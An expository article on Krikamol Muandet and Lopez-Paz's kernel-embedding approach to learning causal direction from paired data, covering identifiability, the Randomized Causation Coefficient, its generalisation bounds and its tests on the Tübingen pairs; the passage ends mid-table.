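# Krikamol Muandet and the learning theory of cause-effect inference with kernel embeddings

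## The problem of causal direction and the idea of learning to solve it

Cause-effect inference is a branch of statistics and machine learning that tries to tell causes from effects in observational data, without an experiment. Its smallest problem is to decide, from a table of paired measurements of X and Y, whether X causes Y or Y causes X. In 2014 and 2015, Krikamol Muandet, David Lopez-Paz and their co-authors proposed training a classifier on many such tables for which the answer was already known, much as one trains a program to sort photographs. Earlier methods each began from an explicit assumption about how causes produce effects. The proposal is interesting because examples might partly replace such an assumption, though it is unclear how far they can.

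*Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the task with a scatter plot of weather stations, where X is a station's altitude and Y its mean temperature. Anyone who knows what the variables represent can tell that altitude causes temperature, because moving a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, while warming a valley doesn't change its altitude. The difficulty is inferring this from the numbers alone. By "X causes Y", Mooij and colleagues mean that the distribution of Y changes when an experimenter forces X to take different values. Such an experiment would reveal the causal direction, but it is often too expensive or unethical.

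Two variables can also move together for other reasons. Countries with more breeding storks have more human births, most likely because larger countries have more of both. Influence can run both ways, or the data collectors may have kept only cases that share some common effect of X and Y. Mooij and colleagues set these possibilities aside and assume that either X → Y or Y → X holds, so the task is to decide which. That is a large concession because, as they point out, researchers in epidemiology and economics often know the direction already and worry about a hidden common cause instead.

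With three or more variables, statisticians can learn something about causal direction by testing which pairs become independent when they condition on a third, but this doesn't work with only two variables because there is no third to condition on.

### Why the joint distribution is not enough

Suppose X follows a standard normal distribution and causes Y through the equation

$$Y = 0.6X + E,$$

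where the noise E is normal with mean 0 and variance 0.64, independent of X. The variance of Y is then 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the covariance of X and Y is 0.6. Means, variances and covariance fix a joint normal distribution completely, so the data form an elliptical cloud that looks exactly the same after one swaps the axes.

Now try the equation the other way round, X = 0.6Y + E′. The leftover term E′ = X − 0.6Y has variance 1 − 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64. Its covariance with Y is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence. The reverse equation therefore fits the same distribution exactly, with the same slope and the same amount of noise. A million further measurements would only sharpen one's estimate of a distribution that both equations share. The tidy numbers are a convenience here. For any slope α and any variances, Mooij and colleagues give the slope of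 the reverse equation as

$$\beta = \frac{\alpha\,\sigma_X^2}{\alpha^2\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

The two equations imply different experimental results. If X causes Y, forcing X to be 2 makes Y average 1.2, whereas if Y causes X, Y still averages 0. So there is a fact about the causal direction, but we can't determine it from the observational data.

The normal distribution is only partly responsible for this ambiguity, because a looser version of the trick works for practically any pair of continuous variables. We can define E as the rank of each measured y among all the values of Y that occur at the same x, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. E has the same uniform distribution at every x, so it is independent of X. Since x and the rank together determine y, we can write Y = f(X, E) for some function f. Exchanging the roles of X and Y gives X = g(Y, E′), with E′ independent of Y.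 If f and g can be any functions, a model exists in both directions and we cannot tell from the data which is correct.

To choose between the two causal directions, one has to rule out some functions or some kinds of noise. Such a restriction may make a causal model *identifiable*, meaning that the joint distribution of its variables determines its direction. The methods researchers had developed by 2014 differ mainly in what they rule out.

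### Two ways to break the tie

The additive noise model (ANM), which Hoyer and colleagues proposed for nonlinear relationships in 2009, requires Y = f(X) + E, with the noise E independent of X. As x changes, the distribution of Y can shift up or down but must keep its shape. The same data seldom have this property when X is modelled as a function of Y. A simple example appears in the doctoral thesis of Lopez-Paz (2016), *From Dependence to Causation*. Let X be uniform between −1 and 1, and let Y = X + 0.5E, with E uniform on the same interval. The scatter of Y is equally wide at every x. In the other direction, y = 0 is compatible with any x from −0.5 to 0.5, while y = 1.5 can occur only if x = 1. The scatter of X shrinks towards the ends of Y's range, so no additive noise model holds from Y to X. In practice, one fits a regression in each direction, measures how strongly the residuals depend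 on the input, and picks the direction where they depend on it less. Hoyer and colleagues proved that data generated by an additive noise model in one direction do not fit one in the other, except for special choices of function and distributions, such as the linear Gaussian case.

Mooij and colleagues call it an empirical assumption that X probably causes Y if an additive noise model fits only from X to Y. Y could still cause X through a mechanism that produces the same distribution, and nobody can say how often this happens. The fit is also hard to test. Regression on a finite sample introduces errors into the residuals, which can make them seem to depend on the input even when the true noise does not. Mooij and colleagues knew of no theoretical result that sets the right threshold for such a test. They avoided the problem by assuming that exactly one direction satisfies the model and comparing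 the two scores, so their method gives an answer even when neither direction fits.

Information geometric causal inference (IGCI), from Daniušis and colleagues in 2010, needs no noise. It rests on the idea that the distribution of a cause and the function that turns the cause into its effect have separate origins, so the cause's density should be unrelated to the function's slope. Take X uniform between 0 and 1 and let Y = X². The density of X is flat and has nothing to do with the slope 2x. Values of Y, however, pile up near 0, where the inverse function, the square root, is steepest. In this example the density of Y is 1/(2√y), which is exactly the slope of the square root, and anyone who took Y for the cause would have to call that a coincidence. For an increasing function f from [0, 1] onto itself, the method condenses the asymmetry into one number,

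$$C_{X\to Y} = \int_0^1 \log f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx,$$

where p is the density of X. Here it equals log 2 − 1, or about −0.31. The same calculation from Y to X gives +0.31, and the rule is to choose the direction with the negative value.

The method makes a strong assumption, that Y is an invertible function of X with no noise. Mooij and colleagues think it is applicable in practice only where the noise is small and the relationship is nonlinear enough (for a straight line both numbers are zero). The user also has to choose a reference distribution, which in practice means deciding whether to rescale the data to the interval from 0 to 1 or to unit variance, and they leave open how to make that choice. Lopez-Paz gives a counterexample to the idea that the cause and the function have separate origins. The distribution of precious stones over the Earth causes their price, but the price is a response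 to that distribution.

He concludes that the conditions behind the existing algorithms are "difficult or impossible to test in practice", and that inferences go wrong when the conditions fail. He also objects to the labour involved. Each method looks for one footprint that causation might leave in the data, so a researcher who thinks of a new footprint must work out a new identifiability condition and a new statistical test, and the list of footprints will never be complete.

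### Guyon's competitions

A series of public competitions offered a way to avoid writing the catalogue by hand. Isabelle Guyon coordinated them for ChaLearn, which runs machine-learning challenges. In *Cause Effect Pairs in Machine Learning*, Guyon, Statnikov and Batu (2019) trace the idea to an earlier "pot-luck" challenge on causality, for which Joris Mooij, Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems had proposed a cause-effect task and supplied a first dataset.

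The first round of the contest ran on Kaggle from March to September 2013. Entrants received thousands of pairs of variables, about a fifth of them real and the rest semi-artificial, each with a label: X causes Y, Y causes X, a third variable causes both, or the two are independent. In the contest, "X causes Y" meant that Y was generated from some function of X and noise. Entrants had to return a score for each pair in a separate test set whose labels only the organisers knew. The organisers asked for fast code in a second round, on Codalab. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht (2014) report in *The Randomized Causation Coefficient* that the second round's training data contained 20,000 labelled pairs.

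With that many examples, the entrants mostly set aside arguments about mechanisms. They computed many summary numbers for each pair and trained a standard classifier on them. Diogo Moitinho de Almeida, who finished first on the private leaderboard of the Kaggle round, wrote a program that generated over 20,000 such features, and later got comparable results with 324.

This worked well by the standards of the field, but nobody learned much about why. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015) objected that hand-made features put theoretical analysis out of reach. In the 2014 preprint, Lopez-Paz and colleagues also noted that the winner of the Codalab round had used features such as the number of distinct values of X, the variance of Y and the largest value of X. They suspected that these raised the score because of biases in the challenge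 data. The suspicion is reasonable, because changing the units of Y changes its variance but not the causal direction. Any trained method might exploit such biases, however it gets its features, since a classifier will use whatever separates the labels in its training set.

### A whole dataset as one training item

Muandet and his co-authors kept the format of the competitions but replaced the features. Each training sample $S_i$ is a complete dataset of pairs (x, y) with a single label $l_i$, which is +1 for X → Y and −1 for Y → X. Swapping a sample's columns and flipping its label produces a second labelled sample. After training, the classifier takes an unseen dataset and returns a causal direction.

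The obstacle is that ordinary classifiers expect a list of numbers of fixed length, and a dataset is a heap of points of any size and in no meaningful order. The authors' answer starts from a *kernel*, a function k(z, z′) that scores how similar two points are. A kernel must be symmetric and positive definite, and this guarantees that it equals the inner product of two vectors, one for each point, in some space that may have infinitely many dimensions. Both papers use the Gaussian kernel

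$$k(z,z') = \exp\left(-\gamma\,\|z-z'\|^2\right),\qquad \gamma>0,$$

which is 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant γ sets how quickly it falls.

A *kernel mean embedding* carries this from single points to distributions. For a distribution P, and for a sample S of n points $z_1,\dots,z_n$ from it, the embeddings are

$$\mu_k(P) = \int k(z,\cdot)\,dP(z), \qquad \mu_k(S) = \frac{k(z_1,\cdot) + k(z_2,\cdot) + \dots + k(z_n,\cdot)}{n}.$$

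The dot marks an argument left open, so each embedding is a function. With the Gaussian kernel, the embedding of a sample is the average of smooth bumps, one centered on each data point. In a cause-effect sample the points are pairs (x, y), so the bumps stand on a plane. This function is also a single vector in the kernel's space, with a length and a distance from other embeddings. The formula on the left describes the true distribution, which nobody observes. The one on the right uses only data and approaches the first as n grows.

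A small example on the line shows what the embedding retains. Let γ = 1 and compare the samples {−1, 1} and {0, 0}. Both have mean 0. The first has the embedding

$$\tfrac12 e^{-(t+1)^2} + \tfrac12 e^{-(t-1)^2},$$

with one half-height bump on each side of the origin, and the second has a single bump $e^{-t^2}$. The squared distance between two embeddings is the average kernel value within the first sample, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average across the two:

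- Within {−1, 1}, the four ordered pairs give (1 + 1 + 2e⁻⁴)/4 ≈ 0.509.
- Within {0, 0}, every pair gives 1.
- Across the samples, every pair gives e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368.

The squared distance is therefore about 0.509 + 1 − 0.736 = 0.773, so the distance is about 0.88. With the simpler kernel k(z, z′) = zz′, the embedding would capture only the mean, and the distance would be 0.

A kernel is *characteristic* if different distributions always have different embeddings. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the kernel zz′ is not. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions*, a long review by Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues (2016), lists this property first among the reasons for using the representation. It matters a good deal for causal direction because nobody knows in advance which aspect of a distribution will indicate the causal direction. Someone picking features by hand may leave that aspect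 out, whereas the embedding keeps every aspect and leaves the selection to the classifier. Lopez-Paz and colleagues add that the features have a simple enough form to allow proofs about the trained classifier's error, and that one can tune γ together with the classifier.

Preserving all the information in the distribution does not help if that information does not determine the causal direction. In the linear Gaussian example, swapping the columns flips the label from +1 to −1 but leaves the distribution and its embedding unchanged. The training set then contains the same vector under both labels, and no classifier can separate them. Lopez-Paz makes this point and describes the approach as "reducing identifiability assumptions to learnability assumptions". With ANM or IGCI, a researcher states what kind of mechanism links cause to effect. A researcher using the new approach supplies examples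 instead, and has to assume that future datasets come from the same source as the examples (called the mother distribution) and that the joint distribution usually reveals the direction. In the 2014 preprint, Lopez-Paz and colleagues wrote that they "speculate" that the second assumption holds, and conceded in a footnote that fully general causal inference is impossible. The approach therefore still depends on assumptions, but researchers can express them by choosing training data, which is much easier than deriving a new test for each kind of mechanism.

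### Muandet's part and the order of the papers

Muandet came to causal direction from the study of embeddings. He trained in two places that worked on kernel methods. According to his biography at CISPA, the German research centre where he now works, he took a master's degree in machine learning at University College London, working with Yee Whye Teh, and then a doctorate under Schölkopf. He passed the oral examination for his dissertation, Muandet (2015), *From Points to Probability Measures*, in Tübingen on 30 September 2015.

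Two strands of that doctorate bear directly on the causal work, and the first is the classification of distributions. In *Learning from Distributions via Support Measure Machines* (2012), Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues extended the support vector machine, a standard classifier that looks for the widest gap between two classes of points, to training items that are themselves probability distributions. They were thinking of uses such as uncertain or missing data. A cause-effect sample fits the same scheme once it has a causal label. Lopez-Paz and colleagues note that the 2012 method works only with kernel-based classifiers and comes without guarantees that it converges on the best available classifier as data accumulate.

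In 2014 Muandet, Fukumizu, Sriperumbudur, Gretton and Schölkopf showed that shrinking the plain average of kernel functions, much as the James–Stein estimator shrinks an ordinary mean, can give a better estimate of the true embedding. The causal work did not use this refinement. *The Randomized Causation Coefficient* cites the result but uses the plain average because it is common and easy to implement.

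That paper was the first of the two. Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Benjamin Recht posted it as a preprint in September 2014 and submitted it to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* the same month. They revised it in February 2015, and it appeared that December as Lopez-Paz, Muandet and Recht (2015), *The Randomized Causation Coefficient*, with Guyon and her fellow organiser Alexander Statnikov as editors. It is short and describes a working method. The theoretical paper, which Lopez-Paz and Muandet wrote with Schölkopf and Ilya Tolstikhin instead of Recht, was published earlier, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Lille in July 2015.

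Lopez-Paz is the first author of both papers and Muandet the second. According to a footnote in the journal version, the project began while Lopez-Paz was visiting Recht at Berkeley. Both papers went into Chapter 7 of Lopez-Paz's thesis, but Muandet lists them among the projects that "only partially influence and inspire" his own thesis, whose core is the work on support measure machines and on estimating embeddings. Muandet had already worked on classifying embedded distributions, and Recht, with Rahimi, had devised the random features that make the embeddings fast to compute. Assigning particular proofs or experiments to particular people would be guesswork.

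## What the theorems guarantee

Muandet's earlier method for classifying distributions came with no proof that it improves with more data. The 2015 paper gives such a proof for cause-effect inference. Its theorems bound how much worse a trained classifier can be than the best classifier of the same kind when each training distribution is known only through a finite table of measurements. Szabó, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2014) had already analysed this kind of data with numerical labels in *Learning Theory for Distribution Regression*. They credit Lopez-Paz and colleagues with the first such results for classification.

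### Two rounds of sampling

To model where datasets come from, Lopez-Paz and colleagues assume a *mother distribution* that generates pairs (P, l), where P is the joint distribution of two causally related variables and l is the causal label, +1 or −1. A simple mother distribution might draw a curve and a noise level at random, use them to generate the second variable from the first, and swap the two variables half the time.

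Training data arise in two rounds. The mother distribution first yields n independent pairs $(P_i, l_i)$. Each $P_i$ then yields $n_i$ independent points, which form the cause-effect sample $S_i$. The learner sees $S_i$ and $l_i$ but never $P_i$. From here on, n counts datasets and $n_i$ counts the rows of dataset i. (Mirrored copies don't add to n, since a copy is not an independent draw.)

The learner can therefore go wrong if it has too few datasets, because the training set may misrepresent the mother distribution. It can also go wrong if each dataset has too few points, because the embedding of $S_i$ may lie far from the embedding of $P_i$.

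### Loss, smoothness and complexity

The classifiers in the theory are functions f that map an embedding to a number. The sign of the number indicates the causal direction, and its size indicates the confidence. The simplest classifiers are linear functionals, which give every point (x, y) a score h(x, y) and average the scores over the distribution.

One would like to choose the f that makes the fewest mistakes, but the count of mistakes jumps as f changes, and minimising it is generally intractable. The usual remedy is a *surrogate loss*, a smoother penalty φ(−l f) that is never smaller than the count it replaces. The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − l f). A correct answer of size 0.8 costs 0.2, a wrong answer of size 0.5 costs 1.5, and an answer of 0 costs 1. The expected loss over the mother distribution is

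$$R_\varphi(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\varphi\left(-l\,f(\mu_k(P))\right)\right],$$

and the classifier's error rate can't exceed it. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also think graded answers suit a problem as uncertain as causal direction.

Let $f^*$ be the function with the lowest expected loss in a fixed class $\mathcal F_k$, and let $\tilde f_n$ be the one with the lowest average loss on the available samples. The *excess risk*, $R_\varphi(\tilde f_n) - R_\varphi(f^*)$, is the extra expected loss from learning with limited data.

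The error bound depends on two properties of the function class. A function is *Lipschitz* with constant L if moving its input by some distance never moves its output by more than L times that distance. Without such a limit, a small error in an embedding could flip the answer. The random forest in the paper's experiments is not Lipschitz. *Rademacher complexity*, written $R_n(\mathcal F_k)$, measures how easily the class fits noise. To define it, we attach a random sign to each of the n training distributions, multiply each output of f by its sign, and average. The average is close to zero for any one f chosen beforehand, but a rich class contains some f that matches the signs. The complexity is the expected value of the largest such average, in absolute value, over the class. For linear functionals of norm at most 1, it is at most 1/√n when the kernel never exceeds 1.

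### Theorem 3 and its proof

Theorem 3 is the paper's main result. It assumes a continuous kernel with k(z, z) ≤ 1, functions f whose Lipschitz constants are at most $L_{\mathcal F}$, a surrogate loss with Lipschitz constant $L_\varphi$, and an upper limit B on the loss. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over both rounds of sampling,

$$\text{excess risk} \;\le\; 4L_\varphi R_n(\mathcal F_k) \;+\; B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} \;+\; 4L_{\mathcal F}L_\varphi\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1+\sqrt{\tfrac12\log(2n/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

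The first two terms come from having too few datasets and the sum comes from having too few points in each. (Here and in Theorem 1 below, the formula puts k(z, z) at its upper limit of 1, which is its exact value for the Gaussian kernel. The paper keeps its average under $P_i$.)

The proof compares three versions of the loss. $R_\varphi$ is the expected loss over the mother distribution. $\hat R_\varphi$ is the average over the n training distributions, computed from their true embeddings. $\tilde R_\varphi$ is the average computed from the sample embeddings, and it is the only one a learner can evaluate. Since $\tilde f_n$ minimises $\tilde R_\varphi$, it does at least as well as f\* on that measure. Its excess risk can therefore be at most twice the largest gap between $R_\varphi$ and $\tilde R_\varphi$ over the class, and this gap splits in two:

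$$R_\varphi(\tilde f_n) - R_\varphi(f^*) \le 2\sup_{f}\left|R_\varphi(f)-\hat R_\varphi(f)\right| + 2\sup_{f}\left|\hat R_\varphi(f)-\tilde R_\varphi(f)\right|.$$

(The main text of the paper drops both factors of 2, but the appendix and the theorem have them.)

The first gap involves only the number of datasets, $n$. It is the usual error in judging a classifier from $n$ independent examples, with true embeddings as the inputs, and a textbook theorem bounds it by $2L_\varphi R_n(\mathcal F_k) + B\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$.

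For the second gap, the authors apply the Lipschitz condition twice, to the loss and to f. The gap is then at most $L_\varphi L_{\mathcal F}$ times the average distance between the true and the sample embeddings. Theorem 1 bounds that distance. For a single dataset, with probability at least 1 − δ′,

$$\|\mu_k(P_i)-\mu_k(S_i)\| \;\le\; \frac{2+\sqrt{2\log(1/\delta')}}{\sqrt{n_i}}.$$

The distance equals the largest difference between a function's true mean and its sample mean, over all functions of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space. Replacing one data point changes the distance by at most $2/n_i$, so it is usually close to its expected value. The 2 in the numerator bounds that expected value, and the square root beside it accounts for the distance exceeding it in an unlucky sample. Setting δ′ = δ/(2n) makes the inequality hold for all n datasets at once and introduces log n into Theorem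 3.

If the Rademacher complexity shrinks like 1/√n, as it typically does, the bound goes to zero as n and the $n_i$ grow, provided log n / $n_i$ also goes to 0. In that sense the procedure is consistent. The condition on $n_i$ is mild because going from ten thousand datasets to a hundred million only doubles log n, so doubling the size of each dataset would keep the ratio unchanged.

### Replacing the embeddings with cosines

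Theorem 3 assumes exact sample embeddings, which require heavy computation. Comparing two datasets of 1,000 points each takes a million kernel evaluations, and 10,000 datasets form about 50 million pairs. Muandet and his co-authors therefore approximate the embeddings with Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features.

The method works for kernels that depend only on the difference between two points. A theorem of Bochner makes it possible to write such a kernel as an average over random waves. For the Gaussian kernel,

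$$k(z,z') = 2\,\mathbb E_{w,b}\left[\cos(\langle w,z\rangle+b)\cos(\langle w,z'\rangle+b)\right],$$

where the frequency w is normal with variance 2γ in each coordinate and the phase b is uniform between 0 and 2π. One draws m pairs $(w_j, b_j)$ once, keeps them for every dataset, and represents a sample S by the m numbers

$$\frac{2}{|S|}\sum_{z\in S}\cos(\langle w_j,z\rangle+b_j),\qquad j=1,\dots,m.$$

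The earlier samples {−1, 1} and {0, 0} have the same mean, but the average of cos(wz + b) is cos w · cos b over the first and cos b over the second. A very low frequency w barely separates them, because cos w is close to 1, while a w near π/2 gives almost 0 for the first sample and cos b for the second. With many random frequencies, some will separate the samples. For 10,000 datasets of 1,000 points and m = 1,000 frequencies, this method takes about ten billion cosine evaluations instead of about fifty trillion kernel evaluations. Any standard classifier can use the resulting vectors.

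The approximation adds an error of its own. Theorem 6 extends the bound to classifiers trained on the cosines. It replaces 2/δ by 3/δ and 2n/δ by 3n/δ in the old terms, and for the Gaussian kernel it adds

$$\frac{2L_\varphi L_Q}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{2}{\sqrt m}\left(1+\sqrt{2\log\frac{3n\,n_i}{\delta}}\right),$$

where $L_Q$ is the Lipschitz constant of the classifiers, now measured in a space that contains the cosines as well. The new term shrinks like 1/√m, up to the logarithm, so m has to grow along with n and $n_i$.

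### The bound in numbers

For the hinge loss and linear functionals of norm at most 1, f stays between −1 and 1 because every embedding has length at most 1, so the loss never exceeds B = 2. Both Lipschitz constants are 1, and the Rademacher complexity is at most 1/√n. Let n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, with 1,000 points in every dataset.

| Source of error | Theorem 3 | Theorem 6 with m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
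| Complexity of the class | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Chance in the draw of datasets | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Points per dataset | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Random features | – | 0.93 |
| Total | 0.54 | 1.48 |

An untrained classifier that answers 0 to everything has a loss of exactly 1, so its excess risk can't be more than 1 and a bound of 1.48 is no help. The bound of 0.54 is not much better. Even if f\* had no loss, Theorem 3 would only put the trained classifier's error rate below 54%, and random guessing achieves 50%. Reducing the third term to 0.05 would take about 80,000 points in each dataset, and reducing the fourth to 0.05 would take roughly 350,000 cosines. The theorems guarantee what happens in the limit. Their bounds are worst-case, so the classifier may do far better in practice, but at realistic sizes the theorems give no reason to expect this.

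Later work suggests that the random features may be less harmful than you would expect from the figure of 0.93. Lopez-Paz notes in his thesis that newer results by Sriperumbudur and Szabó would tighten the approximation bound. In *Scalable and Adaptive Distribution Regression via Random Features*, Wang, Liu and Ding (2026) work out how many features are enough to keep the excess-risk bound at the same order of magnitude as with the exact kernel. Their result is for ridge regression, which predicts a number and penalises squared error, so it doesn't carry over directly to the hinge loss.

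### Do short datasets have to cost so much?

Most of the 0.54 comes from the 1,000-point limit, and the 2015 paper suggests that this is unavoidable. Theorem 4 gives a lower bound to match Theorem 1. Let σ² be the largest variance under P of any function of norm at most 1 in the kernel's space. There are universal constants c and C such that, for any sample of $n_i$ ≥ 1/σ² points, the embedding error is at least Cσ/√$n_i$ with probability at least c. The authors conclude that the rate with respect to $n_i$ "cannot be improved in general".

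This is correct for the error in one embedding, but the excess risk depends on all n embeddings. A sample embedding is unbiased, so its errors average to zero over repeated samples, and the errors in different datasets are independent. The errors can therefore partly cancel during training. The proof of Theorem 3 does not account for this cancellation because it adds up the lengths of the errors and ignores their directions.

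In the worked example, the errors cancel almost completely. Because f lies between −1 and 1, the hinge loss is the straight line 1 − l f. The gap between $\hat R_\varphi$ and $\tilde R_\varphi$ is then at most the length of the average of n independent error vectors, each multiplied by its label. The expected length of that average is no more than 1/√(n $n_i$), or about 0.0003. Even with a generous allowance for chance variation, the third term falls from 0.45 to less than 0.003, and the whole bound falls from 0.54 to about 0.10. Theorem 4 still holds in this example, so it can't be a lower bound on the excess risk.

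Curved losses and nonlinear classifiers are harder to analyze, because an unbiased error in the input no longer gives an unbiased error in the output. *Improved learning theory for kernel distribution regression with two-stage sampling* (Bachoc, Béthune and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the case of ridge regression. It compares the function learned from true embeddings with the function learned from samples of N points each. Earlier proofs bounded the distance between the two by a multiple of 1/(λ√N), where λ is the strength of the penalty on complicated functions. In the regime it singles out, the paper improves this bound by a factor of √n, to a multiple of 1/(λ√(nN)).

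The improvement reduces the number of points needed per dataset. Szabó and colleagues had shown that, with enough points per dataset, ridge regression converges as fast as it would if the distributions themselves were known. In a typical case with $n$ datasets of $N$ points each, their proof required $N$ to be of order $n^{5/4}$, up to a logarithm, while the new one requires only $n^{7/8}$. For 10,000 datasets, ignoring constants, this reduces the requirement from 100,000 points each to about 3,200. Both results assume that the function to be learned belongs to the hypothesis class and is reasonably smooth. The published proofs are for squared error, although it would be surprising if classification behaved very differently.

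$R_\varphi$ measures loss on the exact embedding of a new distribution, but a user has only a table of samples from it. With 1,000 rows, the table's embedding is off by at most about 0.03 on average, which hardly matters in the worked example. With 20 rows, the bound rises to about 0.22. Neither cancellation nor a larger training set can reduce this error.

### The best classifier in the class

Excess risk compares a classifier's risk with that of f\*, which may itself be poor. For the linear Gaussian pairs, both labels are equally likely given P, so every f with values between −1 and 1 has an expected hinge loss of 1. The excess risk is therefore zero however few datasets the classifier is trained on, even though it predicts the labels no better than chance.

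A less extreme limit comes from the class itself. With the Gaussian kernel, no two embeddings are more than √2 apart, so a linear functional of norm 1 has outputs on a dataset and its mirror image that differ by at most √2. Its average hinge loss on the two is therefore at least 0.29, even when the causal direction is obvious. Allowing norms up to 10 would remove this limit, but it would also multiply the Lipschitz constant by 10 and raise the third term of Theorem 3 to about 4.5.

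In *Statistical Learning Theory for Distributional Classification*, Fiedler (2026) proves a result for support vector machines, including those with the hinge loss, that is not limited to comparison with a fixed class. Their expected loss can approach the lowest that any classifier could achieve, whatever the mother distribution, as the numbers of datasets and points grow. As Fiedler points out, a rate for this convergence needs further assumptions, because the "no free lunch" theorem rules out one that holds for every mother distribution. Theorem 3 can give a rate without restricting the mother distribution because it compares $\tilde f_n$ only with classifiers in its own class.

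How well even the best possible classifier performs depends on what the mother distribution contains. Lopez-Paz and colleagues use this to restate identifiability. They call a model identifiable if the mother distribution always gives the same joint distribution P the same label. They remark that the error from having too few datasets can then fall as fast as 1/n, and that learning slows as the labels become more random. They left the details for future research.

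The translation makes identifiability a property of the source of the datasets. If every cause in a mother distribution came in whole numbers and every effect in decimals, the label would be a function of P, and a classifier could learn the causal direction from the rounding. Its expected loss might be close to zero, and the theorems would still apply to it, but it would fail on measurements from elsewhere that were rounded differently.

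The proofs don't cover that second situation, because $R_\varphi$ averages over the same mother distribution that supplied the training data. The paper's tests on real pairs used artificial datasets for training, so Theorem 3 applies to them only if the artificial and real pairs come from the same mother distribution. No theorem in the paper bounds the error when they don't.

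## What the authors' experiments showed

Muandet and his co-authors called their practical method the Randomized Causation Coefficient (RCC), after the random cosines it uses in place of exact embeddings. They tested it mainly on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of real cause-effect samples.

### From a table to an answer

Given a cause-effect sample S, RCC computes one embedding of the x values, one of the y values and one of the pairs (x, y), and joins them into a single list:

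$$\nu(S) = \left(\mu(S_x),\ \mu(S_y),\ \mu(S_{xy})\right).$$

Each embedding consists of m = 1,000 averaged cosines, so the list holds 3,000 numbers. The cosines approximate the sum of three Gaussian kernels with constants 0.1γ, γ and 10γ, where γ depends on the median distance between data points. The widest kernel responds to the overall shape of the cloud and the narrowest to fine detail. Lopez-Paz and colleagues saw no significant improvement from using more cosines. Theorem 6 would require hundreds of thousands, so its bound probably greatly overestimates the error from approximating the kernels with cosines.

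In principle the third embedding makes the other two redundant, since the joint distribution fixes the distributions of x and y. The authors included them because many researchers suspect that cause and effect differ in how each variable's own distribution relates to the conditional distribution of the other. With separate embeddings, the classifier does not have to extract that information from the joint embedding.

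The classifier is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each apply a series of yes-or-no tests to individual numbers in the list. Cross-validation sets the number of trees, between 100 and 5,000. RCC averages the trees' outputs to get a probability for each causal direction, which it uses as its confidence.

*Discriminant Learning Machines*, by Kalainathan, Goudet and colleagues, illustrates what such embeddings can separate. They simulated pairs from Y = sin(ωX + φ) + E, with random ω and φ, and projected the embeddings onto a plane. Several small clusters contained pairs of only one causal direction. A large central cluster mixed both directions, and its pairs had slow waves and a lot of noise. A slow enough wave is almost a straight line, so these pairs come close to the linear Gaussian case, where no method could tell cause from effect.

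### Artificial causes and effects

The Tübingen collection is far too small to train on, so the authors wrote a simulator. It generates each training pair as follows:

1. It draws 1,000 values of the cause from a mixture of c Gaussian distributions with random weights, means and standard deviations, and rescales them to mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It draws 1,000 noise values from a Gaussian with mean 0 and a random variance between 0 and σ₃.
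3. It places $d_f$ evenly spaced points between the smallest and largest value of the cause, gives each a random height from a normal distribution, and fits a smooth curve (a spline) to them.
4. It reads off the height of the curve at each value of the cause, adds the noise, and rescales the result to mean 0 and variance 1. This is the effect.

The authors generated 10,000 such pairs labeled X → Y, then swapped the columns of each to get another 10,000 labeled Y → X.

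The simulator has five settings, θ = (c, σ₁, σ₂, σ₃, $d_f$), where σ₁ and σ₂ control the spread of the Gaussians' means and standard deviations. The authors chose them by looking at the test data without the labels. For each real pair $S_i$ they found the nearest of the N = 10,000 synthetic pairs $\hat S_j$, and they picked the settings that minimised the total squared distance,

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \min_{1\le j\le N}\left\|\nu(S_i)-\nu(\hat S_j)\right\|^2.$$

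Their grid contains 133,100 combinations, and the best-scoring was θ = (3, 2, 2, 2, 5), which specifies three Gaussians and a curve through five points. The criterion only requires every real pair to have a synthetic neighbour, so it doesn't penalise a simulator for also producing many pairs unlike any in the test set.

In every one of these training pairs, the effect is a function of the cause plus independent noise, even after rescaling. The simulator is therefore an additive noise model, and a rather specific one, with Gaussian noise, smooth curves and causes that fall into a few clusters. RCC was supposed to make the assumption of additive noise unnecessary, but it only moves the assumption from the algorithm into the training data. Lopez-Paz and colleagues were fairly open about this in the 2014 preprint, calling their simulator "incredibly basic" and saying that prior knowledge about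 the data should guide its design. Someone who doubts additive noise can rewrite step 4 and retrain.

### The Tübingen pairs

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute assembled the test set by hand from meteorology, medicine, economics and other fields. The version that Mooij and colleagues described in December 2014 contains 88 pairs from 31 datasets. Five of these pairs include multidimensional variables, and the other 83 have only one-dimensional variables. RCC's test used 82 pairs from release 0.8. The version of Mooij and colleagues' study published in 2016 describes 100 pairs from 37 datasets, and the collection has since grown to 108.

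People assigned the labels from background knowledge. Few would dispute that age affects body mass index or that outdoor temperature affects indoor temperature. Other labels are easier to question, such as the one listing Hang Seng Bank's stock return as a cause of HSBC's. On the web page for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Database with cause-effect pairs*, the maintainers warn that they can't guarantee every label.

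Many pairs are also near-duplicates. Eight of the 88 relate life expectancy to the latitude of a country's capital, for men and women separately in four five-year periods. A method that gets one of them right will probably get all eight right, which adds almost ten percentage points to its accuracy in an unweighted test of 82 pairs. To correct for this, Mooij and colleagues give the pairs from each dataset equal weights that add up to 1, and define accuracy as the total weight of the correctly answered pairs divided by the total weight of all pairs.

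### What 81.61% means

The preprint reports an accuracy of 79% and both 2015 papers report 81.61%. The two set-ups differed in several ways:

| | Preprint, 2014 | Papers of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Cosines per embedding | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gaussian kernels | one, γ = 10 | three |
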